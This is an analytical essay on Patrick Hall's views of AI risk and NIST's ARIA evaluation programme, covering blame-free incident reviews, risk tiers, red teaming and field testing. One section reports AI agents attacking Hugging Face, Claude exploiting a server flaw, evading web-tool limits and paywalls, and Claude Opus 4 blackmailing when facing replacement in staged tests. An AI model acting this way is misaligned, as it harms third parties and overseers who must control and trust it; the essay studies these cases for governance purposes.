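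Supporters of blame-free reviews have a good reply to his argument about blame. In these reviews, the people involved describe what happened without fear of punishment, so that the company can fix the conditions that allowed the mistake. An engineer who expects to be fired over a misconfigured test has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the company then learns of the problem later or not at all. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argued for disclosing such incidents quickly, which a company can't do unless its own staff report them first.

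Hall follows part of this approach himself. When he showed his audience the failures of Tay and its successors, he said he reviewed incidents "not to name and shame" but to avoid repeating them. The two positions are compatible if a company separates responsibility for a system from punishment for an honest mistake. A named executive can be responsible for the bank's chatbot and lose the post if the bank ignores known faults, while an engineer who reports a fault keeps her job. Hall's reasons for signing documentation require only this kind of responsibility. Acting on his stronger claim, that governance requires blame, could make the incident records he depends on less complete.

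### The 2023 ranking and the evidence of 2026

In 2023, Hall dismissed risks including shutdown avoidance, resource acquisition, replication and emergent capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosures are reasons to revise that judgement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports one case in which a Claude model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

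These incidents do not show a model trying to survive or gather power. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity cases. Even in those, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide evidence, and sometimes tried to stop. The evidence on shutdown avoidance comes mostly from staged tests. The Jerusalem Post describes Anthropic's 2025 experiments in a simulated company, where Claude Opus 4 used blackmail when it faced replacement. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing that behaviour.

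Hall was therefore wrong to dismiss the whole group of risks, but some of them have turned out to look more like the mundane failures he worried about. An agent can do damage by working around an obstacle without asking permission, even if it has no desire to avoid shutdown.

His scoring method accounts for this better than his ranking did. In 2023 a company could reasonably have judged it very unlikely that its system would break into someone else's. Even with a very high impact, that likelihood gives Tier 4, which most naturally means model testing only. A moderate likelihood is easier to justify for a company that now runs powerful agents with internet access, and with the same impact it gives Tier 2. The bank's chatbot may stay in its earlier tier if it can only write replies. Hall's old advice still suits some companies, and the matrix can be used to identify them.

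The evidence on hacking is also mixed. In the 2024 interview, Hall called intellectual property infringement the "real burning risk" of generative AI and put "impossible hacks" among the less realistic risks. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Some of the software began as a red-teaming tool.

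Hall was right that the attacks would not be impossible ones, but he drew the wrong conclusion about priority. By his own definition, risk rises when a familiar attack becomes more frequent. If the impact is high, a company moves from Tier 3 to Tier 2 when the number of serious intrusions it expects each year rises from five to 20.

Beyond that point, a higher likelihood doesn't change the tier, because the matrix's rows for high and very high likelihood are identical. A company that expects 20 intrusions gets the same tier as one that expects 2,000. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, described the danger as old vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit "at a scale that was once unimaginable". A company facing this kind of threat needs to look at the estimated number of incidents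 as well as the tier.

It also needs to update that number often, and Hall and Atherton's tables set no interval for updates. When Horne gave his warning on November 3, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, his agency reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks. A bank that scored its systems in August and reviews them once a year would rely on the old estimate until the following summer.

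## Red teaming beside model testing and field testing at NIST

In his 2024 interview with The AI Fundamentalists, Hall said that what matters to users is how an AI system behaves in the real world, regardless of how it scores on a fixed set of test data. By that reasoning, a bank that wants to know how often its chatbot will fail has to look at what happens when customers use it.

### What benchmarks leave out

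Hall accepts that developers need benchmarks. Data Community DC, in its notice for one of his talks, describes them as too valuable to abandon. He objects to using them as evidence about the real world. Developers who chase a high score may raise it without improving the product, and test questions can end up in training data. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass to guide development and using it as a certificate that a model is good enough, and Hall's criticism applies to the second use.

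His best example is police use of face recognition. He described New Yorker reporting on experienced officers who "essentially shut their brains off" when a computer named a suspect. In many cases of mistaken face recognition, he said, they arrested someone 30 years older than the person in the picture. An accuracy test of the software could not have revealed this, because the failure also required an officer who didn't compare the two faces. In a written statement to the US Commission on Civil Rights, Kinsey says that nobody has published tests of the systems police actually use on the often grainy photographs they search, although supporters cite NIST's own face recognition tests as proof that police systems work.

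In the same interview, Hall claimed that today's AI memorises and calculates but does not reason or judge. He cited mapping apps that directed Californian drivers towards forest fires because the roads there were empty. AI has since settled major open problems in mathematics, so the general claim has not held. The apps were also weak evidence, because a person who knew only the traffic figures would have chosen the same road.

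The argument about the police doesn't depend on that claim. An officer can trust a brilliant system too much, perhaps more easily than a stupid one, because it is so often right.

### ARIA's three levels

In 2024, NIST announced ARIA, a programme to study what happens when people use AI. *Real World Matters*, a NIST overview of the programme, lists Hall under red teaming as a NIST Associate.

ARIA tests each application at three levels. Model testing uses prepared prompts to confirm that the application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose and report what they thought. With a meal-planning chatbot, a prepared prompt might request a gluten-free recipe, a red teamer would try to get wheat into that recipe, and a field tester would plan a dinner.

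The levels are more useful together because a red teamer can show that a failure is possible, and a field test can then show whether ordinary users run into it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend this combination in *Reality Check*, and Hall is the tenth of the paper's 20 authors. If the field test is large enough, the combination answers his complaint that one person typing prompts learns little about how often a failure occurs.

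ARIA also defines failure more broadly than most red teaming does. Its rules for an application, called guardrails, cover what the application must provide as well as what it must withhold. A chatbot that refuses every question would therefore fail, though a red teamer looking only for forbidden answers might think it very safe.

NIST does not intend ARIA for certification or oversight. A company that takes part learns about its product but can't claim to have passed what Hall calls an audit.

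### The pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which has Hall among its eight authors, reports on the pilot, which tested seven applications from five organisations. NIST chose three harmless scenarios to stand in for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a person's diet and preferences, which stood in for the risk of harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it gave travel advice, which tested whether a model would confidently state things that weren't true.

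The scripts for model testing were short. NIST (2025) lists eight prompts for Meal Planner, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Pathfinder had five about one trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore, and TV Spoilers had three about the sitcom Friends.

The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran public red teaming for the pilot in September and October 2024. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), any adult living in the United States could join the online event, and 457 people enrolled. NIST's instructions suggested, for example, getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards, the red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort it had taken and whether they had changed strategy.

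Humane Intelligence then chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers for an event at CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference, in late October. The red teamers attacked systems from four developers and judged how useful the risk categories in NIST's Generative AI Profile were for this work. Kennedy and colleagues describe a US government partner only as "undisclosed" and do not mention Hall as an organiser.

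Field testers had an easier task. They began with a conversation on a subject of their choice, then spent as long as they liked using an application to plan a meal or a trip, or to learn about a series. They also answered a questionnaire about whether the information seemed helpful, accurate and complete, and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

Seven annotators made 1,582 judgements on 508 of the resulting dialogues. Asked whether an application had violated a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers. Among the judgements that NIST classes as calibrated, the share was 18%, or 49 of 267. Neither figure measures how often the applications would fail in public use, because the dialogues include deliberate attacks. If annotators can't always tell whether a chatbot has broken a rule about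 recipes or television, they will find it even harder with medical advice or political persuasion.

### How a measurement tree combines the results

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) propose combining all this evidence in what they call a measurement tree. Individual answers sit at the bottom, and each point above them summarises the points directly below it, using a rule the designers choose. Suppose four answers score 1, 3, 2 and 2, and the designers pair the first two and the last two. If the rule is the mean, each pair scores 2 and so does the whole tree. If it is the maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the tree scores 3.

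ARIA's version, the Contextual Robustness Index or CoRIx, converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The pilot measured only validity and reliability, roughly whether the application did its job and did so consistently. Greenberg and colleagues built trees for three applications, using 196 sessions and the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

For the meal planner, the annotators' judgements of the model-testing dialogues gave five scores: 9.00 for not operating as claimed, 7.00 for failing to address the request, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. Their mean is 6.30. In red teaming, the annotators' average was 3.74 and the red teamers' own was 3.05, which combine to 3.39. The field testing score, calculated in a similar way, was 2.80. The top level of the tree takes the highest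 of these three results, so the meal planner's overall risk score is 6.30.

| Test | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Combined score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against ranking the applications by these scores, because each used a different model for a different task and the method does not yet account for uncertainty. But comparing the three levels of testing within each application supports Hall's case for using them all, since red teaming determined the combined score for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers and model testing for Meal Planner. In all three applications, annotators also scored the red teamers' dialogues higher for guardrail violations than the dialogues from field testers' ordinary use.

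Taking the maximum keeps a bad result at one level from disappearing into an average. With a mean at the top, the meal planner would have scored 4.16. But the maximum also tends to come from whichever level has the least reliable data, because small samples produce extreme results more often. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. They also suggest that the model may have struggled with automated prompts sent one at a time. Several of the prompts read like replies, including one that complains about missing cheese, which an application could hardly answer well without context.

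A developer who saw only the 6.30 would know none of this. Even if the developer halved every problem that field testers met, the combined score wouldn't change. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. A tree lets a reader see the results behind that number.

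Greenberg and colleagues also define a stricter way to compare two trees of the same design. One is lower than the other only if it scores no higher at any point. A new version of a product that does better in red teaming but worse in field testing would be neither above nor below the old one. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a ranking, but it means the company has to decide which problem matters more.

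### What the scores leave out

These trees don't measure how serious a failure is. In the meal planner's field tests, annotators scored low-value information at 7.42 and guardrail violations at 2.50, and the two counted equally towards the average. Yet a recipe containing nuts could kill someone with an allergy, while a tedious introduction is only a nuisance. NIST plans to explore giving some answers more weight than others.

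The red-teaming score has a similar weakness. It includes unnatural dialogue, which scored close to 5 for all three applications, though a conversation with someone trying to break a chatbot is bound to sound odd. It also omits the red teamers' answers about effort, which would be especially useful to a company worried about real attackers.

Rare harm can also be missing from the field-testing scores. The trees summarise field testers' opinions with medians, and the median answer on whether TV Spoilers had revealed a spoiler was 0, the lowest possible. If all 19 field testers had used that application, nine could have read a spoiler without changing the median. The testers also rated the application poorly for helpfulness and completeness. It may have been too cautious, and red teamers hunting for spoilers would probably miss that fault.

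The results are also evidence that users' experience should not be the final test. Field testers thought the meal planner was fairly accurate, giving it a risk score of 2.03 for accuracy, but annotators scored the same dialogues at 5.12 for out-of-date information. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed elsewhere. Hall's police example supports the same conclusion, because the officers who arrested the wrong people were presumably satisfied with the system. The effects of using a system are a better test of it than users' opinions, and ARIA is right to collect expert judgements as well.

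### Cost, speed and artificial settings

ARIA has been slow. NIST ran the pilot in the autumn of 2024 and published the report in November 2025, by which time developers had released newer models. The programme overview had scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025, but in June 2026 NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page still listed only material from the pilot. A company could test its own product faster, since NIST had to develop the method as it went along, but the company would still need to recruit people, protect them and read what they wrote.

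Schwartz and colleagues concede that surveys and close observation cost more and take longer than using existing data. They propose shared testing centres and want evaluators to automate the parts that prove useful. Hall and Atherton limit the expense by reserving experiments with users for high-risk systems.

The samples were also too small for what Hall wants field testing to do. The pilot's field testing could reveal common annoyances, but not how often rare harms occur. If none of 19 people encounters a particular failure, it could still affect about 15% of users. Schwartz and colleagues envision hundreds or thousands of field testers who return over days or weeks, so researchers can see how the testers' habits change.

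Its settings were artificial too. Field testers imagined a trip and said how likely they were to take it. In Hall's police example, the harm came when officers acted on the software's answer, and a test that ends with a questionnaire stops before that kind of harm can occur. Results from the stand-in scenarios also may not carry over to the real risks. Developers work hard to stop their models from helping with weapons but have little reason to train them to withhold the ending of a sitcom, so a model that reveals spoilers may still protect dangerous information well. The scenarios are safe for volunteers, but NIST would have to show that success in one predicts success against the risk it represents.

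*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which Hall did not write, also recommends pairing red teaming with other tests and warns against relying on automated tests of single replies. More broadly, it proposes that red teaming cover a system's whole life, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Later, it would examine the data, suppliers, monitoring, and what happens to stored conversations when the system shuts down.

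ARIA could not have done this, because NIST received finished applications and tested them from outside. Hall wants companies to ask many of the same questions, but he mostly treats them as governance and keeps red teaming for attacks on the system. His narrower usage makes it easier to say who is responsible for what. Under the broader one, critics come in before a company has spent its money, when they can still stop a bad idea. A company could get both benefits by giving the early review to its risk managers and letting a red team challenge their conclusions.

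### From the pilot to a planning manual

On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which Hall wrote with six colleagues. The pilot report describes an evaluation that NIST ran, while the manual outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, in which the evaluator plans red teaming as part of a larger study. An evaluator who follows the pilot's example has to write down what counts as a violation before the attacks begin, tell the red teamers what they are trying to cause, and keep the dialogues and the red teamers' own accounts for annotators to compare.

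NIST's researchers decided which questions would count towards the CoRIx score only after the pilot's testing was finished. People who make that choice with the data in front of them can unintentionally favour the questions that give the result they expect. NIST said in the pilot report that it would match future questions to the score while designing them.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a similar effort by the agency, a draft framework that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on a single shared test. The draft is open for comment until October 6. A bank that builds its own evaluation can avoid the pilot's most artificial feature by choosing field testers who are customers and really want to know why the bank refused them a loan. It can also check months later whether the chatbot's answer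 led them to do something that cost them money.
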